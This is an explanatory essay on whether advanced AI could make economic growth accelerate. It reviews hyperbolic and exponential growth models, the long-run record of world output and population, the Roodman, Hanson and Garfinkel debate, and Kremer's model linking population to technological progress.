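# Could advanced AI make economic growth accelerate?

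## What would it mean for growth to speed up?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of the goods and services an economy produces. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about whether advanced AI could make growth much faster than it is now, and whether growth would then keep accelerating. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount of it comes from people meaning different things by "faster growth".

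Steady growth raised incomes greatly in the 20th century without speeding up. An income that grows 2% a year is about 7 times as large after a hundred years, and one that grows 3% a year is about 19 times as large. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows even the Great Depression as a temporary departure from that trend.

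The 2% refers to income per person in a frontier economy, meaning a country at the leading edge of technology, which cannot grow by copying others. Growth for the whole world is measured by gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP equals population multiplied by average income, so it can grow through either or both. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, puts GWP growth since 1900 at about 3% a year. GWP can grow faster than frontier incomes because population grows and poorer countries catch up. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by catching up, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast a frontier economy can grow.

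### Inputs, technology and returns

Growth models usually start from a production function, an equation that gives output from the inputs an economy has. A standard one is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital, which economists use as their measure of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Adding 1% more capital raises output by about α per cent, and adding 1% more labour raises it by about 1−α per cent.

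If firms compete and pay for each input what one more unit of it would add to output, then α is also the capital share, the fraction of all income that goes to the owners of capital rather than workers. In their review of growth models, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) put this share at about one third across the developed world, where it has been roughly constant. They also note that the evidence suggests labour and capital replace each other less easily than this equation implies, so the equation is only a convenient starting point.

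If α is one third, doubling the number of machines while keeping the same number of workers raises output by only 26%. Doubling output with machines alone would require eight times as many. Davidson gives the example of a world that keeps making laptops. The first billion go to the workers who gain most from them, but once there are ten billion, another billion makes little difference because nobody is free to use them. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

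Nobody observes A directly. Economists infer it as the growth left over once they have counted the inputs:

growth of Y = growth of A + α · (growth of K) + (1−α) · (growth of L)

If an economy's output and capital both grow by 3% a year and its workforce grows by 1%, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 for total factor productivity (TFP). That remainder includes everything that lets the same inputs yield more, from new inventions to better management, as well as any errors in the data. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) recounts that economists had recognised by the mid-20th century that investment in more factories and workers could not explain industrial growth, because rich countries were getting more out of any given amount of labour and capital in 1950 than in 1870.

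If K and L both double while A stays fixed, output doubles, because this amounts to building and staffing a copy of every factory. If A doubles too, output quadruples. The effect on growth depends on which inputs an economy can build up from its own production. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of the input. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can invest more in them, but human labour today is not, because richer societies do not have more children. Here, an economy has increasing returns if doubling all its accumulable inputs more than doubles its output.

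Roodman gives a small example in which investment can increase every input. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 a year. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36. A generation later, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. Output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold, even though the share of it invested stays the same. The example ignores wear and tear, and it assumes that a unit of research spending always buys the same amount of progress. If ideas get harder to find, the acceleration is weaker and may vanish.

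### A higher level, a higher rate, a rising rate

Suppose a technology makes an economy 10% more productive, firms take ten years to adopt it, and the economy would otherwise grow at 2% a year. Growth rises to about 3% for the decade and then returns to 2%. This one-off rise in the level of output leaves the economy permanently 10% larger than it would have been, but growing no faster than before.

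If growth instead goes to 3% and stays there, this economy is almost exactly the same size as the other after ten years and 2.4 times as large after a hundred. Its growth is exponential, which means that the percentage rate is constant and each doubling takes equally long, although people often use the word to mean that something is accelerating.

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, so that each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last. The growth rate of such an economy might also pass through 3% in its first decade, and ten years of statistics could not distinguish it from an economy with a level effect or a new constant growth rate.

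Trammell and Korinek classify AI's possible effects on growth in a similar way. Growth could fall, or it could rise permanently to a higher rate, as when the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. It could also accelerate without limit, which they call a Type I growth explosion, or accelerate so fast that the equations give infinite output at a finite date, which they call a Type II explosion.

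### Explosive growth

In most of this literature, "explosive growth" means GWP growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson uses that threshold. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) more strictly require GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Without that condition, a rebound from a catastrophe would count. If output fell by 40% in a disaster and then rose by 50%, the world would still be poorer than before.

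| Growth per year | Time to double | Increase over 10 years | Increase over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 7 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 19 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | about 14,000 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 250 billion times |

The last cell is a good reason to doubt that anything could grow at 30% for a century, but that doubt doesn't carry over to a decade or two. According to Davidson, at that rate electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950, would take seven years, and going from the first commercial mobile phone to 3.5 billion smartphone users would take four. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes a similar comparison by Matt Clancy, who studies the economics of innovation. Ten years of 20% annual growth in income per person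 would bring about as much progress as 90 years at 2%.

The definition sets a minimum growth rate but doesn't require the rate to keep rising. Growth at a constant 30% a year would be explosive, although it is only exponential. Growth can also be superexponential without being explosive, as it would be if the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% over several centuries. A level effect, or one-time rise in output, could pass the threshold if it were large and quick enough. A tenfold rise over eight years, for example, is growth of about a third each year, even if growth then stops. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such a surge, caused by automation packed into a short period, as a separate route to explosive growth. One speaker in *The Great Inflection*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, requires the fast rate to last at least a decade, which excludes the briefest surges. Some authors also use "explosive"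 to mean faster than exponential, so authors can appear to disagree when they are only using the word differently.

### An equation that reaches infinity

The most dramatic forecasts come from a particular kind of superexponential growth, called hyperbolic, in which the growth rate rises with a power of output. Write g0 for today's growth rate and Y0 for today's output. Then

growth rate = g0 · (Y/Y0)^b

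If b is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, a larger economy grows faster.

If g0 = 3% and b = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, each time output doubles, so it reaches 4.2% after one doubling and 6% after two. Each doubling therefore takes about 71% as long as the one before it. The first takes 19.5 years, and the next three take 13.8, 9.8 and 6.9. (The first is shorter than the 23 years in the table because the growth rate starts rising immediately.) Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings take a finite total of about 67 years, at which point the equation gives infinite output.

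Calculus gives the same date directly. Under this rule the quantity (Y/Y0)^(−b) falls in a straight line, as 1 − b·g0·t, where t is the number of years from now. Output becomes infinite when that line reaches zero, which happens after

1/(b·g0) years

and 1/(0.5 × 0.03) is 67. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. As Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, point out, any positive power will produce one, however small. The exponent only sets how far off it is. With b = 1 it is 33 years away, and with b = 0.1 it is 333.

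Erdil and Besiroglu write the same law as dY/dt ~ Y^c, where dY/dt is the yearly addition to output and c measures the returns to accumulable inputs, so c is 1 + b. If returns are increasing, c is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If c is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a tiny change in one number flips the outcome, and that forecasts of explosion are a trivial consequence of this sensitivity. The sensitivity is real, but it is at least as much a problem for forecasts of permanently steady growth, because exponential growth requires c to be exactly 1. Davidson found that models which try to explain growth from within usually produce exponential growth only if some parameter takes one exact value.

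Growth can also accelerate forever without a singularity. The later, 2023 edition of Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describes a case in which the growth rate itself grows at a constant rate. If growth starts at 3% and that rate rises by 2% of itself each year, to 3.06% after the first year, the first three doublings take 19.0, 13.7 and 10.8 years. These times are so close to those in the hyperbolic example that more than forty years of real, noisy data would barely distinguish the two paths. But this path never reaches infinity, and it takes 115 years to reach 30% growth, compared with 60 on the hyperbolic path.

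Infinite output is impossible, so economists read the infinity as the point where the model has failed. The model can still be useful before then. Trammell and Korinek observe that physics also rules out eternal exponential growth (at 2% a year, output would grow about 400-million-fold in a thousand years), and nobody discards the ordinary models for that reason. The possibility worth discussing is that growth roughly follows the equation for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. Robert Solow, whose own model helped make steady growth the standard assumption, thought the comparison too generous, joking that passing every bound "before Christmas" is different from passing every bound eventually.

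The models reach infinity partly because they use calculus, which treats progress as infinitely many, infinitely small steps, each of which spreads around the world at once. Real inventions take time to spread, and Roodman notes that such delays are enough to prevent an infinity. His own example, which moves one generation at a time, produces 4, 36 and 1,764, and every later number is also finite. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) makes the same point about a related hyperbolic model, which does not diverge when time moves in steps. Even without the infinity, growth still accelerates and the numbers become enormous.

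A model can also fail long before its singularity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and, with some humour, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. A forecast of explosive growth therefore depends more on when the model fails than on whether output could ever become infinite. In the example with g0 = 3% and b = 0.5, output after 40 years is about 6 times today's and growth is 7.5% a year. After 60 years output is 100 times today's and growth is 30% a year. A shortage in year 40 would prevent explosive growth, but the same shortage in year 65 would come too late to do so.

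## Did the world economy accelerate over the long run?

In 10,000 BCE, when farming was beginning, perhaps 4 million people produced $1.6 billion worth of goods a year. In 2019, 7.6 billion people produced $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much (both in 1990 dollars). These figures come from a series that Roodman (2020) assembled from earlier scholars' work in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The growth rates below are calculated from the same series.

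| Period | Population growth per year | GWP growth per year | Time for GWP to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004% | 0.005% | about 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12% | 0.13% | 550 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.05% | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.16% | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.46% | 0.52% | 130 years |
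| 1820–1870 | 0.41% | 0.84% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 0.79% | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 21 years |

Growth clearly sped up over the whole span, but not in every period. It was slower in the first millennium CE than in the millennium before, and it has been slower since 1973 than in the quarter-century after the Second World War. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses a series by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, finds a similar pattern. From the year 0, output took about 1,000 years to double, and the next doublings took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next one took 20 years.

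The dispute is over the shape of the rise. Growth may have always tended to increase smoothly with the size of the economy, or it may have increased in a few separate jumps. It may also have jumped only once, around the Industrial Revolution, with little to explain before then. The answer affects what we can infer about the future, and it depends heavily on the oldest figures, which are the least reliable.

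### Where the early figures come from

Roodman takes his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, as the economist Michael Kremer had done in 1993. Such estimates draw on ancient censuses in Rome and China, and on how many people a given kind of farming can feed per square kilometre. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but scholars have mostly copied and adjusted each other's numbers, so this agreement is limited evidence that the totals are accurate.

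Early incomes are even harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated average world income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for later dates. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes $400 per person, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. He also assumes that income moved in step with population between these dates, so before 1500 the table's GWP column mostly follows its population column, with small adjustments. This assumption probably causes at least one error. Historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 because population fell.

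DeLong found that income and population growth rose together between the early 19th century and about the Second World War, and he filled the gap by projecting that relationship back to a million years BCE. Roodman points out that this applies a pattern from the period when people were escaping subsistence to the long period before they had. The two methods even give opposite trends for the first millennium, when average income falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's estimates but rises from $404 to $494 in DeLong's.

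Roodman gives early observations less weight, using rough margins of error for world population from a climate-modelling database called HYDE. The margins are ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. If 8 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE rather than the estimated 4 million, which is within the margin, and the estimate of 5 million for 5000 BCE is right, then population shrank over those five thousand years. No plausible error could turn 0.1% growth into 3%, so we can be confident that the modern economy has grown much faster than earlier ones. Whether growth was already accelerating before 1500 is much less certain.

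### One accelerating curve

Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot based their 1960 population curve on 24 estimates going back to the year 0:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted past world population to a curve that reaches infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The typical error was about 7%, over a period in which population rose more than tenfold. Because the curve's exponent is almost exactly 1, population doubles whenever the time remaining until that date halves. This is the hyperbolic law with b close to 1, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of people. The paper argues that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural hazards better instead of competing until it stops growing. Extended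 into the past, the curve puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

For three decades the real population was ahead of the curve. Umpleby, a systems scientist, keeps a list of the follow-ups, which includes articles in the journal *Science* titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In 1968, when population growth peaked at 2.1% a year, the curve's growth rate was only 1.7%. But birth rates fell, and in the mid-1970s real growth dropped below the curve's rate. By 1990 the real rate was 1.7% and the curve's was 2.7%. The population had built up enough of a lead to stay ahead for a while longer.

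With Roodman's population figures, actual population stays above the curve until about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has it above the curve in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* says population departed from the curve around 2000. After that the gap widened quickly. The curve gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and 10.9 billion for 2010, when there were 6.9 billion. For 2019 it gives about 23 billion, three times the actual population.

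So the best-known forecast of this kind failed. It was a forecast of population, though, and income per person was rising as population growth slowed, so total output stayed closer to an accelerating path. Roodman prefers output for this reason among others, since he thinks it a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. In outline, his equation for GWP is

growth rate = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

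Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. The first term represents output that people reinvest in whatever makes them productive, and B is the exponent that the last section called b. The second term, δ, is steady decay, as when a society loses knowledge or its tools wear out. In full, the equation is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

where dt is a very short time and dW is a tiny random step whose typical size σ scales. A shock changes Y, and Y then changes later growth, so luck accumulates. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, every later discovery tends to come sooner as well. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories rather than one path. Earlier work mostly drew a curve through the data and treated the misses as separate accidents.

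Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, about one per decade after 1950. It gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, far enough above zero that acceleration is not in doubt within this model. In projections from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043. These probabilities assume that the equation is right, which is the main uncertainty.

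The date does not depend much on the level of the ancient figures. When Roodman lowered all his GWP figures, the earliest ones most, the median moved to 2050. When he raised them in the same way, it moved to 2043. But both checks shift all the early figures in the same direction, so they test whether scholars' estimates are consistently too high or too low, not whether the early path had a different shape. Other choices matter more. With annual data after 1950, the median is 2073. With DeLong's series, stopped at the year 2000, it is 2022, which has already passed. Fitted to population instead of output, the same model gives 2175.

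Putting the fitted values into the equation (s is 0.000147 and δ is close to zero) shows where it goes wrong. For the economy of the year 1, it gives growth of about 0.16% a year, but recorded growth over the next thousand years averaged 0.04%. For 1870 it gives 0.7%, but growth to 1913 averaged 2.1%. For 2019 it gives about 7%, roughly twice the actual rate and faster than the world economy has ever grown. This overestimate explains much of why the predicted singularity is so near. With the actual average growth of 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, the formula 1/(b·g0) from the last section puts the singularity in about 2068, some twenty years after Roodman's date.

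Roodman ran a fairer version of this test by fitting the model only to data before each date and comparing its forecasts with what happened. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four values since 1990 were at low percentiles. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would expect from earlier history.

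Roodman also fitted the model to data going back to 1 million BCE. In that version, an economy as small as the earliest one has a 98% chance of never taking off. Either humans were very lucky or the model leaves out something important. He thinks it surely does, and gives as one example the tendency of population growth to absorb gains in income. He also doubts that the same parameters could hold before and after the evolution of language.

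### A few separate steps

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of exponential periods, or modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) found that three modes (hunting, farming and industry) fitted two million years of world output well, as did a simple sum of four exponentials. In a later version, Hanson (2000) dismissed the population figures that DeLong used for before 10,000 BCE as forty-year-old speculation and replaced them with newer estimates, some from genetics. Roodman doubts that the newer estimates are better, because genetic evidence can only show how many people left descendants, not how many were alive.

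The growth of a sum of exponentials can speed up suddenly even though each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose a new activity makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else barely grows. Total output barely grows for the first century. After 150 years, the new activity has doubled ten times and is as large as everything else, and the growth rate of the whole economy then approaches that of the new activity. On this view, the Industrial Revolution was when a faster-growing process became large enough to noticeably affect total growth.

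According to *Phase Shifts*, a summary of Hanson's argument, output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era, and each new mode of growth has been 150 to 300 times faster than the last. Those figures imply that output doubled every 135,000 to 270,000 years under hunting. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the current doubling time at about 15 years. He argues that the change from farming to industry is not finished, and that doublings will eventually take about six years.

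Roodman's figures fit the farming mode fairly well. Between 5000 BCE and 1500, output in his series doubled every 920 years on average. Annual growth varied between 0.04% and 0.17%, and was higher at the end than at the start. In Roodman's own equation, growth rises much more over the same period, from about 0.02% to 0.3%. The margins of error are too wide to tell which description is better.

Hanson then extrapolates to a fourth mode. If growth again sped up by a factor of 150 to 300, starting from a mature industrial economy that doubled every six years, the economy would double every week or two. He suggests that this mode could begin within the next century but describes the evidence for this as weak. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his condition that a new transition would have to resemble the old ones. His three modes include only two transitions, which provide little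 evidence about the size or timing of a third.

The easiest part of Hanson's forecast to check is that the industrial economy would approach a doubling time of six years, which means growth of about 12% a year. It has not been moving towards that rate. Output took 15 years to double in the period ending in 1975, 20 years in the period ending in 1995, and 19 years between 2000 and 2019.

### One break, and a record too poor to show more

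Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* disputes the claim that growth was roughly proportional to output until the 20th century. He argues that the data from before the Industrial Revolution are too poor to show whether growth had been accelerating much by then. If so, almost all the evidence for the claim comes from the Industrial Revolution itself. A hyperbola will fit twelve thousand years of data well if growth was very slow for most of that time and fast at the end, whatever happened in between. In the table above, the growth rates before 1700 are all below 0.2% and do not rise steadily.

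Garfinkel considers Hanson's exponentials the neatest alternative, but the one he finds most likely is that growth in each era followed no simple pattern, with a rough limit on how fast it could go. He also gathers radiocarbon evidence that farming led to separate accelerations in different regions, which a single world total hides. He would be surprised if a single variable, a noise term and a few constants could describe all of this.

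French incomes also suggest a late start, with clear acceleration only after 1820. Roodman uses France as a stand-in for the economic frontier, partly because it has good wage and price records from 1280 onward. In his series, French income per person rises from $1,050 in the year 1 to $1,853 in 1400 (in 2011 dollars) and is still only $1,867 in 1820. It then rises by 65% in fifty years. Incomes were unusually high in 1400, after the Black Death, but even from 1300 to 1820 the rise is only 27%. France is only one country, though, and total output can grow while income per person stays flat, if population grows too.

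Roodman replied that Garfinkel rejects too narrow a claim, namely that the growth rate was proportional to output. That would mean B = 1, which is what Kremer had found for population, whereas Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Any B above zero still gives acceleration and a singularity, so showing that B is not 1 doesn't rule them out. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the data. If the early figures can't show whether growth was accelerating, they can't show that B was above zero before the Industrial Revolution either.

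Roodman also replies that anyone can fit any shape to the past and call the misses noise, so to compare two shapes fairly, one has to specify how the noise behaves and then check. If a curve is wrong, its misses usually come in runs, with several observations in a row too high and then several too low. Kremer ran checks of this kind and Garfinkel did not, so Roodman sees no rigorous sense in which the stepwise account fits better. But Roodman acknowledges that his own curve fails this test, with a long run of high values in the 19th century and falling ones since 1960. His formal test does reject exponential growth, but only at one constant rate for the whole period, which nobody in this debate defends, and not at two or three different rates.

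Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and sees a significant chance that the episodes are all over, but he disputes that an episodic pattern makes another acceleration less likely. If each of Hanson's growth modes multiplies output by a few hundred before giving way to one that is a hundred or more times faster, each mode is shorter than the last and their total length is finite. A sequence of steps can therefore lead to a singularity, just as a smooth curve can. He adds that he knows of no simple theory that would produce such steps. Another participant in the discussion suggested that they could arise without any sudden change in technology, if a region or industry growing faster than the rest of the world became large enough to affect the total.

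### What each reading implies for the future

If the smooth curve is right, faster growth is overdue. Anyone who relies on the curve has to treat the last fifty years as a pause, which Roodman thinks is possible, and explain why the pause should end. Roodman takes the 2047 result to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could shrink dramatically as well as expand. He doesn't use the date as a forecast.

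On Hanson's reading, we should expect steady growth today, and that steadiness is almost no help in predicting when a new mode will begin. World statistics would also give little warning. An industry that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year. It adds 0.4 percentage points to world growth when it makes up 1% of the economy, and about 4 when it makes up 10%. If the rest of the economy barely grew, the industry would go from 1% to 10% in about seven years. Its share of the economy would be a better early sign than GWP.

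If only the Industrial Revolution stands out, the record contains one large change in the growth rate after thousands of years of slow growth, and there is no trend to extend. A date like 2047 then has no basis, but that doesn't show that growth can never change again. In the report that Open Philanthropy summarises, Davidson argues that someone who trusts none of the models still knows that growth has risen greatly over history, and that 120 steady years are too few to rule out a further rise.

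Roodman argues that even a small probability that his model is right should matter a great deal, because its average forecast for future output is infinite. That average comes entirely from cases where output has passed every physical limit and the equation is meaningless, so it is a poor reason to consider acceleration more likely. The historical record is consistent with a second break in growth, but its likelihood depends on what caused the first, which output totals cannot show.

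## Why would growth feed on itself?

The usual explanation for why growth accelerated before the late 19th century is a feedback loop, which Davidson summarises as more ideas, more output, more people and then more ideas again. The loop works only if knowledge stays just as useful when more people share it. Otherwise population growth would leave each person with less knowledge to use, as it does with land.

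### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, separates rival inputs, which only one user can have at a time, from non-rival inputs, which any number of people can use at once. A hammer is rival. The ability to add is also rival, because a person who has it can't be in two places, and teaching a second person takes as much work as teaching the first. A design is non-rival, because nobody has to work it out again once it exists. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a cheap mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from fatal dehydration. The same recipe can be used to treat every child, although each child needs a separate dose.

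Romer uses a firm that makes disk drives to show how this affects production. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double the storage it produces, it needs another factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. The firm would have doubled all its inputs, including the engineering, and tripled its output, so it has increasing returns.

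One more computer makes one worker more productive, while a new program can make everyone who has a computer more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, not the number per person. If more people find more ideas, everyone can benefit from all of them.

Non-rival ideas don't guarantee rising incomes, though, because more people also means less land for each. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, models both effects. In the model, if the gains from ideas are too weak, technology and population keep growing forever, but income per person falls back to subsistence and an industrial revolution never happens.

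### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into a short model. It starts with a production function that uses technology, people and land:

Y = A · P^(1−m) · T^m

Y is output, A is technology, P is population (everyone works) and T is land. The exponent m is land's share of income, for which Kremer considers one third a generous estimate. The amount of land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Dividing by P then gives income per person:

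Y/P = A / P^m

Better technology raises income and a larger population lowers it.

The next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When income is above subsistence, more children survive and the population grows until the extra income is gone. When income is below subsistence, the population shrinks. Kremer's simplest version assumes that this happens immediately, so income per person never changes. P^m then has to rise in proportion to A, which means that

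growth of P = (1/m) · growth of A

With m at one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Finally, Kremer assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something however many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a given percentage. Twice as many people then improve it twice as fast:

growth of A = g · P

where g measures how inventive one person is. Combining the last two equations gives

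growth of P = (g/m) · P

The growth rate of population is proportional to the number of people, which is the hyperbolic law with an exponent of 1.

Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year, and their population grows by 0.06% a year as a result. At 200 million people, those rates double to 0.04% and 0.12%, and at 400 million, population grows by 0.24% a year. The first doubling of the population takes about 830 years, and the next three take about 420, 210 and 100. Growth speeds up because more people have ideas and each idea reaches everyone, even though nobody becomes cleverer or richer.

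Kremer also considers the case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and so a smaller and smaller percentage. The population growth rate is then proportional to P^(2/3) instead of P. Growth still accelerates, though more slowly, because the number of inventors grows faster than each inventor's percentage contribution shrinks.

The assumption about subsistence has reasonable support. Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) cites estimates that English real wages were about the same in 1800 as in 1300, and that Chinese wages were lower at the end of the 18th century than in the first century. In Ireland, the potato allowed the population to grow substantially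 in the century before the Great Famine, but living standards did not improve.

Real populations take time to adjust and can only grow so fast. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, technology eventually improves too quickly for population growth to keep up, and income per person starts to rise. The model can therefore produce something like the Industrial Revolution without any special event in the 18th century. It also implies that population growth will later slow if richer parents choose to have fewer children.

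### Population and its growth rate

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population from 1 million BCE to 1990. He divided this span into 37 periods and regressed the population growth rate in each period on the population at its start. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.026, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82.

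The fit looks excellent, but it is much weaker for early history. The table compares some of Kremer's growth rates with those his slope implies.

| Period | Population at the start | Recorded growth per year | Growth implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 million | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| 1–200 CE | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1200–1300 | 360 million | 0% | 0.19% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
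| 1900–1920 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

In the fourth millennium BCE, population grew nearly twenty times as fast as the slope implies. This hardly affects the 92% of variation that population explained, because most of the fit comes from the last few centuries. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope stayed about the same but that share fell to 62%.

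Kremer argues that the pattern is older than the Industrial Revolution. In his figures, average growth was below 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. When he weights longer periods more heavily, the relationship is statistically significant in samples ending at any date after 4000 BCE. These results rely on the same doubtful early estimates as the curves in the last section, so they can't settle the dispute over whether growth was already accelerating before 1500.

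Population's effect is also hard to isolate because population and technology affect each other and both rose over time. Cities, writing and long-distance trade spread over the same millennia and could have sped up invention too. Kremer replies that few things rose in a pattern that matches growth rates. The calendar year, for instance, explains almost nothing once population is in the equation, because growth rates didn't rise steadily with time. That rules out a simple time trend, but not some other cause that accelerated along with population.

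### Five places cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test avoids most of the problems with early world totals. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If people at first lived at similar densities everywhere, the larger regions had more people and should have advanced faster. By 1500 they should have had better technology and, because better technology lets the same land feed more people, denser populations.

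Kremer also used the model to calculate the population density each region should have reached, choosing the value of g/m that matches the actual density of Europe, Asia and Africa.

| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
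| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The population of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If land area made no difference, the chance of the four regions that remained inhabited ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

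The model matches the ranking of the regions well but not the sizes of the gaps between them. The calculated density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. To match the figure for Europe, Asia and Africa, Kremer also needed a value of g/m more than six times the slope in his regression. He suggests that the estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE may be too low, and that Africa south of the Sahara should perhaps count as a separate region. With 10 million people and sub-Saharan Africa counted separately, the calculated density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

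Five regions is also a very small sample. A large landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates, so land area could have helped for reasons other than the number of inventors. This objection is weaker for Tasmania, where people once made bone tools and then lost the ability. Small groups can evidently lose technology, which the simple model doesn't allow. Despite these problems, the comparison is better evidence that population matters than the regression is, because land area was fixed long before any of the inventions.

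### Large populations that did not take off

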